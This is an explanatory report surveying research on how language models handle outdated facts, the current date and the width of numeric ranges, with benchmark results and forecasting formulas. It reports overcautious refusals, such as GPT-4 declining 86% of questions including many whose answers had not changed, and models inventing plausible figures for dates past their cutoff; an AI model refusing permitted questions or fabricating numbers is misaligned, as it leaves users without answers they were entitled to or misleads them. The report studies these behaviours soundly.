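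Much newer models are unevenly accurate even about a single event. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34 and its 10,035 wards and communes to 3,321. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models on the change, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5. Those two named the correct successor for all 29 provinces that had been merged into others. But even when the question mentioned the reform, GPT-6 named the right new ward only 40% of the time and Opus 5.5 65%, though some of the failures may have been empty replies. Claude Haiku 5.5 and three other models gave the correct new province for 68 to 84% of the affected wards, but the correct new ward for at most 4% of those whose names had changed. A model may likewise give last year's population for a country but a much older figure for one of its districts.

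### Older answers from models that know newer ones

A model may give an old figure because it never learned a newer one, or because it learned both and the older one prevails. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, separate several such cases. They used dated histories from Wikidata, a public database of facts, to sort models' answers into five states. Their examples come from Llama 2, with a cutoff of September 2022:

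| State | Has the fact changed since the cutoff? | Question | Model's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | Head of the Bank of England in 2014 | Carney | Carney |
| Anachronism | No | Owner of Dynabook in 2020 | Toshiba | Sharp |
| Obsolete-current | Yes | Governor of Pennsylvania in 2024 | Wolf | Shapiro |
| Stale recall | Yes | Coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026 | Tuchel | Luis Enrique |
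| Confabulation | Yes | Coach of NK Lokomotiva in 2026 | Bilić | Jelavić |

Wolf was still governor at the model's cutoff, so that answer was as recent as the model could give. Tuchel had left Paris before the cutoff, so that answer was already out of date when the training data ended. For a statistic, this difference would affect how wide the range should be. A model that widens its range to cover drift since its cutoff will add about the right amount if its figure was the latest available then. If the figure was already three years old, the range will leave out three years of drift.

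The full dataset has 3,511 queries about 1,342 facts, covering heads of government, coaches, chairs and company owners. Elbadry and colleagues tested whether a model's signs of uncertainty reveal which facts have changed since its cutoff. They used six models of up to 9 billion parameters, small by today's standards, with cutoffs from September 2022 to June 2024. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen changed fact above a randomly chosen unchanged one, so guessing scores 0.5.

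Uncertainty measures based on the probabilities of the model's words, agreement among repeated answers, or classifiers that predict errors did no better than guessing, with average scores between 0.49 and 0.56. In 31% of cases where the model recalled outdated information, it was less uncertain than in a typical correct answer. If the same is true of numbers, a range based only on how sure a model is of its memory will often be too narrow for an outdated figure.

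A simple classifier that the researchers trained on the models' internal activations did much better, scoring 0.80 to 0.93. It can't be reading news of the change, since that came after the training data ended. Some of its success may come from recognising which kinds of facts change often. To test this, the researchers compared it with a formula that uses only a fact's history:

chance of a change = 1 − exp(−*ρ* × years since the cutoff)

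Here *ρ* is how many times a year the fact changed before the cutoff. The formula scored 0.71, better than any of the uncertainty measures, and the classifier scored 0.91 on the same queries. So the activations seem to contain information beyond the rate of change. But the classifier scored only 0.78 on facts that rarely appear with a date in a large collection of training text, compared with 0.95 on those that appear with one most often. This would make it less useful for obscure statistics.

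In a simulation where an assistant could check only 20% of its answers, the classifier found 63% of the outdated ones, the formula 49%, and a measure of uncertainty 45%. The classifier could therefore help an assistant decide when to search, but it doesn't estimate how old an answer is. It also needs access to the model's activations, which users of commercial assistants don't have.

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, looked specifically for models that hold the newer fact but prefer the older one. They collected 8,746 changes of office-holder between 2010 and 2024 and compared the probabilities that a model gives to the old and the new name. A case counts as a conflict if

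*P*(old name | question) > *P*(new name | question)

but the new name becomes clearly more probable once the question includes a date such as "As of 2024". The researchers excluded cases where the model seemed not to know the new name at all. The bar was fairly low, since a model passed if it gave each piece of the name a probability of about 5% on average when the question had a date.

The researchers tested four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, none trained as a chat assistant. The conflict rate in the cases that passed the filter ranged from 4.1% for the smallest model to 10.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. Across all 8,746 cases, each model preferred the older name slightly more than half the time, so only a small share of these preferences were conflicts of this kind. The researchers say their rates don't estimate how often real users would run into the problem.

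Putting a short date in front of the question recovered the newer name in 61 to 81% of the conflicts. This rate is high partly because the researchers had selected cases that responded to a date. The comparison with a general instruction is more informative, since asking for the most up-to-date fact recovered the newer name in only 15 to 42% of the same cases.

The Vietnamese reform shows that the problem persists in recent models. At least 20 of the 67 models could name the right new province for at least half of 80 affected wards when the question mentioned the reform. Without that hint, 14 of the 20 gave the new province alone in at most 11% of their answers. Adding "as of" and a recent month to the question raised this share to as much as 100%.

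The wording of the questions explains some of this. They gave an old address, including a district that no longer exists, so a reader could reasonably take them to be about the old map. Phan and Nguyen therefore also asked about wards by their new names, choosing names that had already existed before the reform. On these questions, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 almost never gave the old province alone, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still did so 82% of the time.

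For statistics, these results suggest asking for a figure "at the end of 2025" instead of "the latest figure". But a model asked about a date beyond its knowledge may make up a plausible number, as Claude Sonnet 3.5 did for quarters after its cutoff.

### Whether telling a model the date helps

In September 2025 the programmer Simon Willison reported that Google's Nano Banana model had treated December 2024 as the future, although its documented knowledge cutoff was June 2025. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite this as an example of what happens when a model is wrong about the current date.

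They measured that idea by asking the model what year it is and by looking at its choice of verb tense. A model continuing the words "In 1960 there" will probably choose "was", and for a year far in the future it will probably choose "will". The model's implied current year is the first year for which the present and future forms are more likely than the past ones. In 13 models without chat training, the implied year differed from the end of the training data by about ten months on average. So a model that hasn't been told the date writes as if its training data had just ended, which would make every remembered figure seem more recent than it is.

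The researchers then trained a small model, OLMo 2 with 1 billion parameters, to use a year given in its system prompt (the operator's instructions, which come before the user's question). They gave it each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. When asked, the model stated the right year 94.6% of the time, but the year implied by its verb tenses matched in only 1.7% of cases.

The second number needs careful reading because the implied year always stayed between 2019 and 2030, so at most 12 of the 351 targets could have matched. The test also counted failures for years such as 1900, which no real assistant would need. The model's verbs matched when the prompt gave 2029, but still implied 2024 when it gave 2041. The test therefore shows that the two ideas of the present are largely separate, but it is weak evidence of how well an assistant can move its sense of the present forward by a year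 or two. An edit to the model's weights also supports the separation. It moved the implied year to within six years of the target in all eight trials but left the stated year at 2022 or 2023.

Larger models gave mixed results. Qwen 3.5 with 27 billion parameters always stated the year it was given, and its verbs matched 53.3% of the time, the best result of any model. The 9-billion-parameter version also stated the right year every time, but its verbs matched only 1.1% of the time. Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters stated the right year only 29.6% of the time.

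A model could also choose the wrong verb tense and still calculate the age of a figure correctly. Another test in the same paper is closer to the problem with statistics. The researchers asked about 18 things that recur or change regularly, such as the most recent Winter Olympics, using three wordings for each. A model that names Pyeongchang as the latest host is answering as if it were between 2018 and 2021. The prompts didn't give the date, and the researchers counted an answer as current if it was right for 2023, when the training data ended.

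The two OLMo 2 models without chat training gave the current answer only 4% of the time. They gave a real but older answer 81% of the time and invented one the other 15%. After chat training, the models declined to answer 54% of the questions, invented 5% of their answers and gave the current answer 25% of the time. The same models' verbs implied a year close to the end of their training data, so a model can implicitly represent the present date fairly well and still recall old facts.

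Phan and Nguyen tested whether giving newer models the date changes the facts they state. They put the current date in the system prompt of 12 models with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and ten still gave only the old province in 68 to 100% of their answers. With reasoning on, GPT-6 and Kimi-K3 still did so 70 to 78% of the time. The date was more effective in the question itself. When the question began with "as of" and the date, and reasoning was on, seven of eight models never gave the old province alone.

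This is a problem because chat software usually puts the date in the system prompt. Giving the model a tool to look up the date didn't solve it either. Without reasoning, five of six models never used the tool unless instructed to, and when the date was already in the conversation as a tool result or an earlier message, 69 to 99% of answers still gave only the old province.

A date in the question can also lead a model to change answers that are still correct. Some wards belonged to provinces that had kept their names, so the right answer had not changed. Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 began to place such wards in neighbouring provinces, and their accuracy on these wards fell by 18 to 21 percentage points. The equivalent error with statistics would be adding growth to a population that has stopped growing. These experiments used one reform, mostly 80 wards and a single run per setting, so the exact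 percentages matter less than the large gap between the two positions of the date.

### What time-sensitive benchmarks measure

*Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (Dhingra, Cole and colleagues, 2022) introduced TempLAMA, an early test of facts that change. It has 50,310 fill-in-the-blank queries for the years 2010 to 2020. For example, the correct completion of "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for" is Real Madrid for 2012 and Juventus for 2019. The score, out of 100, measures how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one.

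The paper also describes an effect it calls averaging. A model that has read both that LeBron James plays for the Cavaliers and that he plays for the Lakers may end up with little confidence in either. With numbers, the same confusion can produce a value between two figures, as when Claude Sonnet 3.5 mixed first and revised GDP figures.

As a remedy, the researchers put the year in front of each training text. The model's TempLAMA score was 28.1 without the years and 29.6 with them for the period the training text covered, and 19.8 without and 22.2 with them for the two years after it. They also found some evidence that models trained evenly across the years become uncertain fastest about facts that change often. A model would need to do this to give ranges that widen properly as its numbers age, but the researchers showed it only on small hand-written sets of questions.

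*Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces TDBench, which comes closest to testing whether a model knows which date its answer belongs to. TDBench generates questions from databases in which every fact has a start and an end date, so updating the database also updates the answer key. It checks the dates a model gives as well as the answer. A model that correctly names the king of Sweden but gets the start of his reign wrong therefore fails, although it would pass the usual test, which checks only the answer.

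On 6,177 questions built from Wikipedia data, eight models gave the correct current answer 56.9% of the time on average. When the dates also had to be right, the average fell to 35.2%, so about 38% of the correct answers came with a wrong date. GPT-4o fell from 73.9% to 48.8%, and Gemma 2 27B from 69.3% to 32.8%. This suggests that "as of 2024" in an answer doesn't prove the figure describes 2024, though all eight models date from 2024 or earlier and current ones may do better.

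A third benchmark, evolveQA, tests how the form of a question affects the answer. As Phan and Nguyen describe it, Nakshatri and colleagues built its 922 questions in 2025 from updates published by Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and the World Health Organization. Models often picked the current answer from a list but gave an outdated one when they had to write their own. A hint with a date before the model's cutoff made little difference to accuracy. A multiple-choice test can therefore make a model seem more up to date than it will be in conversation.

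Most of these benchmarks ask for names, such as those of office-holders or teams, and mark each answer right or wrong. They can detect stale knowledge but don't test whether a numeric range has the right width. A former governor's name is a wrong answer, but Portugal's population a year ago may differ from today's by only 0.3%, so a modest range would contain both. A benchmark for numbers would have to ask for the figure, its reference date and an interval, and check whether the intervals widen enough as the figures get older.

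## How fast quantities change and how much the range should widen

Even when an assistant knows how old its figure is, it has to judge how far the true value may have moved since the figure was recorded. Most research has tested the simpler skill of judging how long a fact is likely to stay true.

### How long a fact stays true

Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, used the term *fact duration prediction* for estimating how long a fact will stay true. Given the statement "The last Summer Olympic Games were held in Athens", a system should answer four years. They trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on dated facts from Wikidata and on news sentences that mention a length of time, then tested it on questions people typed into a search engine. BERT came within three years of the right duration for 65% of the facts, compared with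 11% for a baseline that always guessed the average. Its average error was still more than eight years, so it must have missed many of the other facts by well over a decade.

Zhang and Choi used these predictions to lower a system's confidence as its knowledge aged:

adjusted confidence = original confidence × chance that the fact lasts at least as long as the time since training

If a system is 80% sure of an answer that has a 50% chance of staying true for three years, its confidence after three years should be 40%. One study tested this adjustment on 322 questions, using two systems trained on answers from 2018. By 2021, 157 of the answers had changed. The adjustment cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 26.5 to 13.1 percentage points for one system and from 43.3 to 23.5 for the other. GPT-4 declined to answer 86% of the same questions, including 79% of those whose answers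 hadn't changed.

Later work asked chat models directly whether the answer to a question is "evergreen" or will change. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) introduced EverGreenQA, a set of 4,757 questions in seven languages, most of them from real users of an AI assistant. Models are scored by F1, which penalises both missed and false classifications and has a maximum of 1. Random guessing scores 0.637. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.875 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.807, while a small classifier the researchers trained for the task scored 0.906.

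The models' uncertainty about their answers was a much poorer guide to whether those answers change, with correlations between 0.17 and 0.35 in the eleven models tested, all of them open models from 2025 or earlier. An assistant would therefore do better to judge whether a fact changes than to rely on its uncertainty about the answer. GPT-4o seems to have done something similar when deciding whether to search the web, since its searches followed the evergreen labels much more closely than any measure of uncertainty.

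A yes-or-no label for whether an answer changes over time would put a share price and a census count in the same class. Piryani and colleagues therefore sorted the 4,031 questions in their dataset, RecencyQA, into twelve classes by how soon the answer should change, from "within an hour" to "never". Six open models had to pick the class from the question alone. Without examples, they were right 29 to 40% of the time. With examples, the best model, Gemma 3 27B, chose the right class 52% of the time and the right class or a neighbouring one 79% of the time.

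Those percentages measure agreement with another model, because the labels come from asking Llama 3.3 70B thirteen times and taking the most common answer. When three people labelled each of 240 questions, their majority choice matched the dataset's label 76% of the time. So some of the "errors" are probably reasonable disagreements, such as whether a few months or a year is the better description.

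For 1,121 of the questions, the right class depends on circumstances. The leader of the Olympic medal table can change within hours during the Games and not at all for years afterwards. US inflation may need closer watching in unstable times. Piryani and colleagues gave Gemma each of these questions with two descriptions of the situation that called for different classes. It was right about 47% of the time for one description and 45% for the other, but got both right for only 14.8% of the questions. If the two results had been unrelated, that share would have been about 21%. The lower figure suggests that the model often chose the same class whatever the situation.

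### From "has it changed?" to "by how much?"

How long a fact stays true is a more useful question for names than for quantities, because an outdated quantity may still be close enough. For a quantity, an assistant needs to know how much it changes as well as how often. A central bank, for example, can leave its interest rate alone for a year and then move it by half a point in an afternoon.

Pletenev and colleagues list outdated answers in older datasets. One is the population of a city, which went from 7.2 million in a 2018 dataset to 7.4 million in 2025, a change of less than 3%. Another is Africa's largest economy, which changed from Nigeria to South Africa. Both answers count as outdated, but "a little over 7 million" would have remained a useful answer to the population question throughout, while the name of a country can't be rounded.

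Measures of how often web pages change have the same limitation. They can help decide when to fetch a page again, but not how wide a range should be. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026), which deals with how long a search system can reuse a stored page, uses half-lives of 3 hours for live scores and prices, 15 hours for financial and news facts, 16 days for corporate and policy facts, and 22 days for historical and definitional facts. The 22-day figure presumably reflects edits to the pages, since the date of a battle doesn't change.

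### A formula for the width

The illustrative calculation below combines standard forecasting formulas with the sources of error described earlier. Nobody has tested it as a rule for AI assistants.

This section uses logarithms because growth compounds. On a log scale, doubling and halving are steps of equal size, and the range for a quantity can never reach below zero. For small changes, a difference in logs is almost the same as a percentage change, so a difference of 0.02 is about 2%.

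Let *D* be the figure's age in years and *s* the typical error of the estimate for today. The square of *s*, its variance, has four parts:

*s*² = *a*² + *m*² + *u*²*D*² + *v*²*D*

- *a* is the typical recall error.
- *m* is the typical error from measurement and later revision.
- *u* is the uncertainty about the yearly trend, such as a population's growth rate.
- *v* is the yearly volatility, the typical size of the random change in one year.

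The central estimate is the remembered figure projected forward along its trend. The 90% range runs from that estimate divided by exp(1.645 × *s*) to that estimate multiplied by the same factor.

The first two parts don't depend on age. The last two together give the uncertainty in the drift. An error in the trend adds up in the same direction every year, so after four years it is four times as large as after one. Random changes partly cancel, so their typical total after four years is twice as large as after one. This is why the trend's uncertainty is multiplied by *D*² and the volatility's by *D*.

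Both age terms follow from a textbook result. *Prediction intervals*, a section of a forecasting textbook, gives the typical error of a forecast *h* steps ahead when the trend comes from *T* past steps:

*σ* × √(*h*(1 + *h*/*T*))

Here *σ* is the typical random change in one step. Squaring the full expression gives *σ*²*h* + (*σ*²/*T*)*h*². The first term is the volatility term, and the second is the trend term, because an average of *T* yearly changes has a standard error of *σ*/√*T*. An assistant that remembers ten or twenty past values of a statistic could therefore estimate both terms. It would take the yearly changes in the logs of those values, use their average as the trend and their standard deviation as the volatility, and divide that standard deviation by the square root of the number of changes to get *u*.

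Forecasting software sometimes leaves out uncertainty about the trend. According to *Prediction intervals too narrow*, one common function in the statistical language R ignores this uncertainty, while another includes it. Even the second function doesn't account for the possibility that the model is the wrong kind or that the future won't behave like the past.

Adding the four variances also assumes that the errors are independent, which is doubtful for the first two. Ahmed (2026), in *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions*, gives the general sum for a first-published value and the revision that follows it:

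variance of revised value = variance of first value + variance of revision + 2 × covariance

The covariance is zero only if the two are uncorrelated, and the same is true of recall and revision errors. If each is typically 1%, the combined error is 1.4% when they are uncorrelated, 1.7% when their correlation is 0.5, and 1% when it is −0.5. Claude Sonnet 3.5 tends to blend first-published and revised GDP figures, which shows that a model's recall error can already contain part of the revision. It is safer to measure the two together, by comparing the model's answers with the latest vintage, and to use that one error in place of *a* and *m*.

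### A population and a price after two and a half years

Take a country whose remembered population is 10.0 million, in a figure that is now 2.5 years old. Its population grows by 1.2% a year, with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, and recall, measurement and revision together have a typical error of 1.5%. Growth carries the central estimate to 10.0 × 1.012^2.5, or about 10.3 million. The typical error is

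*s* = √(0.015² + 0.003² × 2.5²) = 0.0168

and 1.645 × 0.0168 is 0.0276. The 90% range extends about 2.8% either side of 10.3 million, which is 10.0 to 10.6 million.

The figure's age hardly affects the width of the range here, since a brand-new figure with the same 1.5% error would need about ±2.5%. Age does change the range's position. An assistant that repeated the old 10.0 million would give a number at the very bottom of the range, so projecting the figure to the present matters more than widening the range.

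This example leaves out volatility because it treats growth as a constant that we know imperfectly. But if the 0.3 points came from ten years of growth rates, those rates must have varied by about 0.95 points from year to year (0.95/√10 = 0.3), and they will presumably keep varying. Adding that volatility widens the range to 9.9–10.7 million. Nau explains in *Notes on the random walk model* that ranges around a simple trend line widen very slowly with time, while those of a *random walk*, in which each change starts from wherever the last one ended, widen very rapidly. Most economists think that trend-line ranges are too narrow for economic data.

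Now take an asset whose last known price was 100, with a volatility of 60% a year and no assumed trend. Recall error is negligible by comparison. After 2.5 years,

*s* = 0.60 × √2.5 = 0.949

and exp(1.645 × 0.949) is 4.76. The 90% range runs from 100/4.76 to 100 × 4.76, or about 21 to 476. Nobody could use that to decide anything, so the assistant needs to search, and how to word the answer if it can't is a matter for a later section.

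With the same inputs, the two ranges widen like this:

| Age of the figure | Population, millions | Asset price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9.8 to 10.3 | 75 to 133 |
| 1 year | 9.9 to 10.4 | 37 to 268 |
| 2.5 years | 10.0 to 10.6 | 21 to 476 |
| 10 years | 10.7 to 11.9 | 4 to 2,267 |

A ten-year-old population figure supports a much better estimate than a one-month-old price, which is a good reason not to apply one rule, such as adding 5% a year, to every kind of number. The figure's date also matters much more for some quantities than for others. If a model is wrong by a year about the age of its population figure, the range shifts by about 1%, but the same mistake about the price could make the range far too narrow.

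A price assumed to have no trend may still have one. Nau points out that a trend that is small compared with the random steps, as in stock prices, is very hard to estimate from any finite history. With 25 years of data and 60% volatility, the standard error of the trend is 12 percentage points a year. Including this error would widen the range from 21–476 to about 19–514, a small change because volatility already accounts for most of the width.

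### Quantities that return to a normal level

Unemployment doesn't wander off without limit. After a recession it usually falls back, and after a boom it usually rises, so the random part of the formula should stop growing at some point. *Forecasting Methods*, a teaching page, gives the variance for a series that is pulled back towards its average:

*σ*²(1 − *φ*^(2*h*)) / (1 − *φ*²)

Here *φ* is the share of a gap from the average that remains after one step. If *φ* is close to 1, gaps last a long time and the series behaves like a random walk for years. If *φ* is smaller, the variance soon settles near *σ*²/(1 − *φ*²).

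Suppose a country's normal unemployment rate is 5% and the last known rate was 8%. Suppose also that 70% of any gap from the normal rate remains after a year, and that the typical random change in a year is one percentage point. (Percentage points work better than logs for a rate like this.) After 2.5 years, 41% of the gap should remain, so the central estimate is 6.2%. The typical error is 1.28 points, and the 90% range is 4.1 to 8.3%. Treating unemployment as a random walk would give a central estimate of 8% and a 90% range of 5.4 to 10.6%.

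After ten years, the random-walk range is 2.8 to 13.2%, while the other range is 2.8 to 7.4% and would barely widen after that. The narrower range depends on knowing the normal level. If the economy has changed so that 7% is now normal, the range is centered too low and won't widen enough over time to make up for it. The formula should therefore include uncertainty about the normal level, just as it includes uncertainty about the trend for a population.

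### What breaks the formula

These calculations assume that the trend and volatility stay as they were in the years used to estimate them, and that the statistical office keeps counting the same way. If the method changes, the new count can fall outside the range, as it did for Portugal's population. With the old count of 10.75 million for the end of 2024, growth of about 1% a year and the errors from the worked example, the formula would have given a 90% range of 10.6 to 11.1 million for the end of 2025, but the count under the new method was 11.42 million.

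That miss is 3.3 times the typical error. Under a bell curve, a miss that large should occur about once in a thousand cases. It is more likely that 1.5% was too small an allowance for revision, or that revisions don't follow a bell curve. In most years the corrections are small, but occasionally a new census or method moves the count by 6%.

An assistant could use an error of about 3% instead of 1.5%. The range would then have been just wide enough to include 11.4 million, but it would also be twice as wide for every country whose count didn't jump. The wider range would get a better average interval score only if a break like Portugal's affected more than about one country in ten. A 90% range can leave out rarer events and still be calibrated, but its misses will tend to affect many related questions at once, because the same revision changes the population of every district and every per-capita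 figure.

Past data can hide this risk. When an office changes its method, it usually revises earlier years too, so the new series looks smooth. Anyone who estimated Portugal's volatility from the revised series would miss the jump between the old and new versions. Estimating the size of revisions requires both. Ahmed's proposed forecasting model uses ALFRED, an archive of earlier versions of economic data. It distinguishes the first published value from the value on record 180 days later and treats neither as final. So far he has tested the software only on synthetic data.

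A *rebasing* of gross domestic product (GDP) has a similar effect. The statistical office updates the reference year behind its calculations and often adds activities that it used to miss. The level of GDP can jump suddenly, while growth rates change much less. A remembered growth rate may therefore still be usable after a rebasing, even when the remembered level of GDP and any ratio of debt to GDP are not.

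Currency reforms are easier to understand, but the formula fails completely for them. If a government removes six zeros from its currency, a salary of 5,000,000 becomes 5, and no sensible range around the old number includes the new one. The same problem arises with a company's loss per share when the company merges its shares. Ahmed advises recording changes of unit and definition and, where necessary, treating the data on either side of the break as separate groups. An assistant can do something similar by giving the currency and date with the amount.

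A war changes the quantity itself. In the worked example, a population 10% below the central estimate would be more than six typical errors away. Trend and volatility from peaceful years can't predict such a loss, and if the war began after the knowledge cutoff, the model has no information with which to adjust them. Zhang and Choi acknowledge that predicted durations have the same weakness. A fact that normally changes once a decade can change after a year, leaving the system too confident. They add that typical durations also change over time. For example, the title of world's tallest building has passed to a new building more quickly as technology has advanced.

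### Whether models project forward or repeat old values

The formula carries a figure forward along its trend, and a study of inflation forecasts tested whether a model does the same when the date is its only cue. Alam and colleagues, whose paper the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco published in February 2026, asked GPT-4 Turbo every hour from 13 May 2024 to 30 June 2025 for US consumer price inflation in the current month and each of the next twelve. The model had no web access, and OpenAI's documents gave its knowledge cutoff as April 2023 in some places and December 2023 in others. The researchers also asked it for forecasts as if from earlier dates, back to January 2019.

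They compared the estimates for the current month with those of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland. The typical misses below are the square roots of the mean squared errors they report:

| Period | GPT-4 Turbo's typical miss, points | Cleveland Fed's typical miss, points | GPT-4 Turbo wrong about direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 to April 2023, asked afterwards | 0.47 | 0.31 | 24% |
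| May 2023 to April 2024, asked afterwards | 0.48 | 0.13 | 67% |
| May 2024 to June 2025, asked live | 0.28 | 0.10 | 54% |

After the earlier cutoff date, the model did worse than chance at predicting whether inflation would rise or fall from the month before. Its forecasts for the following year also became rigid, starting at about the same level and following nearly parallel lines regardless of what inflation had done in the meantime.

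In its first live answer, the model put inflation at 2.9% in May 2024 and 2.3% a year later, a plausible return to normal rather than a repeat of its last known value. But it gave much the same path month after month. Its errors were still smaller in the live period than before the cutoff, because inflation had become steadier. A range of half a point either side of its estimate for the current month would probably have included most of the outcomes, but it would have failed badly if inflation had surged again.

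The prompt may have contributed to the rigidity. It included "Jan2024: 3.2%" as an example of the format, and Alam and colleagues say they can't rule out that the model treated the example as information. When they added the top ten Bing results to the prompt, the forecasts moved more but didn't necessarily become more accurate.

The better results for earlier dates are probably due in part to memorization. When the model was asked to forecast May 2022 inflation as if it were May 2021, 17.5% of its answers were 8.6%, even though inflation had not exceeded 5% in the previous ten years. The actual figure was 8.53%. *Fake Date Tests* (2026) tested Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 for the same problem by asking for economic forecasts with both real and false dates. The forecasts differed markedly for many periods, which suggests that a date can trigger recall of memorized information about that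 time.

Newer models also understate change, at least in survey measures of a country's values, which are an unusual kind of statistic. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash how people in 40 countries would answer ten questions from the World Values Survey, on subjects such as religion and national pride. They placed the models' answers and the real survey results on a map with two axes, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to self-expression. In the ten countries with a clear trend, the models reproduced only 45 to 68% of the movement between the first and last surveys. In the four countries where little had changed, the models' answers moved more than the survey results.

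When the question named no year, the survey closest to the models' answers was on average 4.5 to 7.0 years older than the country's latest. Those numbers probably exaggerate the lag, because the researchers compared answers only with surveys already published, so a random error could make an answer look old but never too new. Adding the year of the latest survey to the question brought the answers no closer to its results, which is harder to attribute to the comparison method.

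Models seem to express more uncertainty about the more distant future. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) compared estimates of future sea-level rise from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 with those of human experts. For all three, the spread of estimates grew with the projection year and the amount of warming. But the models' central estimates for 2050 under high warming were about half the experts' (65 against 120 millimetres), so a range that widens appropriately may still be in the wrong place. Both models' training data may also have included the original expert study.

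Access to current news clearly improves estimates. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, GPT-5 with web search estimated sixteen US indicators about as well as the professional consensus overall, although models remained weaker on consumer prices. GPT-5's estimate of March 2026 inflation stayed near 2.7% in early April, then jumped to about 3% within a few hours on 8 April, the day a government report showed an unexpectedly large fall in gasoline stocks and the Federal Reserve published minutes that warned of higher inflation. The new estimate was close to the official figure.

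Searching can also make a model react too strongly. In July and August 2026, the same researchers measured how far Claude Sonnet 4.5's predictions of official figures departed from the consensus, in units of each indicator's usual surprise. Its predictions departed by 0.97 on average, while the actual figures departed by 0.62, and it got the direction right only 38% of the time. A team of agents built on the same model reconciled two independent estimates. Its predictions departed by only 0.26, and it got the direction right 54% of the time. The team was the only one of the three setups tested to beat the consensus.

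## How often the intervals that models state contain the truth

A model can adjust a range for the time that has passed and still make it too narrow. Researchers have measured how often models' intervals contain the true value for rough estimates, population statistics and forecasts. The rate is usually below the stated confidence level, by about ten percentage points to more than eighty.

### Scoring an interval

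Several of these tests also report the interval score. Its general form, for any nominal level, is

score = width + (2/*a*) × distance by which the interval misses the truth

where *a* is 1 minus the nominal level.

Suppose a country has 10.8 million people. A 90% range of 9.5 to 10.5 million scores 7.0, which is its width of 1.0 plus 20 times the 0.3 by which it misses. A range of 9 to 11 million contains the truth, so its score is just its width, 2.0, and lower scores are better. Over many questions, a model scores best by giving the range that reflects its actual uncertainty.

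The penalty for a miss increases with the confidence level. The multiplier is 10 at 80%, 40 at 95% and 200 at 99%, so the range that scored 7.0 would score 61 if it were stated as a 99% interval. Scores at different confidence levels therefore can't be compared.

Scores in different units are not comparable, since one question about a national budget could outweigh hundreds about percentages. Qin and Andriushchenko therefore take logarithms of the bounds and the true value before scoring. At the 90% level, a true value that is twice the upper bound or half the lower bound then adds about 14 to the score, however large or small the quantity is.

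### Rough estimates in powers of ten

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested models on FermiEval, a set of rough-estimate questions from Science Olympiad, a school competition. One question is how many pounds of ants there are on Earth. Each answer is the exponent in a power of ten, so the answer to the ant question is 11, meaning 10¹¹ pounds.

In an October 2025 paper, the 99% intervals that three models gave on 500 test questions contained the answer only about 65% of the time on average. The paper tested intervals at levels from 90% to 99.8%. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model, which the paper calls Grok 3 mini in one place and Grok 4 Fast in another. All three were small and cheap even then.

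Asking GPT-4o-mini for a higher confidence level hardly improved its coverage, which was 63% at the 90% level, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. With 500 questions, differences of a few points are mostly noise. Its average score at the 99% level was 238. Since about a third of the intervals missed the truth and the score multiplies the size of each miss by 200, those intervals missed by about three powers of ten on average, though a few extreme answers may account for much of that.

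At least one answer in the key looks wrong. The key says 10¹³ pennies would cover Pennsylvania, but the state has an area of about 119,000 square kilometres and a penny is 19 millimetres across, so the number is closer to 3 × 10¹⁴. A model that gave 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ would have been right but marked wrong. Errors like this lower the measured coverage at every level, but they would have to be very common to explain a shortfall of 34 points.

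Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs*, found the same indifference to the requested level in GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini. They used almost 7,000 questions with numerical answers from finance, medicine and general-knowledge tests. GPT-4o-mini's coverage was:

| Questions | 60% requested | 80% requested | 95% requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 17% | 18% | 21% |
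| Medicine | 60% | 61% | 60% |
| General knowledge | 69% | 68% | 67% |

On the general-knowledge questions, the model's intervals contained the truth about equally often at the 60% and 95% levels, which made it too cautious at 60% and badly overconfident at 95%. The finance results probably exaggerate the problem, because those questions are about particular companies' reports and the prompt, as the paper describes it, contained only the question, not the reports.

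Bahaj and colleagues also found no correlation between interval width and the requested confidence level. On its own, this is limited evidence, because the answers ranged from single digits to trillions and differences in scale would hide any widening. However, they report that measures of relative width led to the same conclusion, and the flat coverage also supports it.

### Population statistics from memory

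*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger models on statistics closer to the ones people ask assistants about. Its 400 questions were drawn from four sources: a personality survey, the US health survey NHANES, an international collection of health statistics, and job listings from Glassdoor. Examples include what percentage of people in Germany are "extremely high in Conscientiousness" and what share of Americans in 2017–2018 had smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their lives.

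The team calculated most of the answers from raw data, so the exact numbers are unlikely to appear in any published text. A model has to estimate them from related information it learned in training. Eleven models gave a central estimate and a 95% interval for each question. They included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and cheaper models from the same companies.

The models' intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did. The rate was 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and only 9.5% for the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. It was 20.0% for GPT-5.2, even though that was one of the strongest models available at the time.

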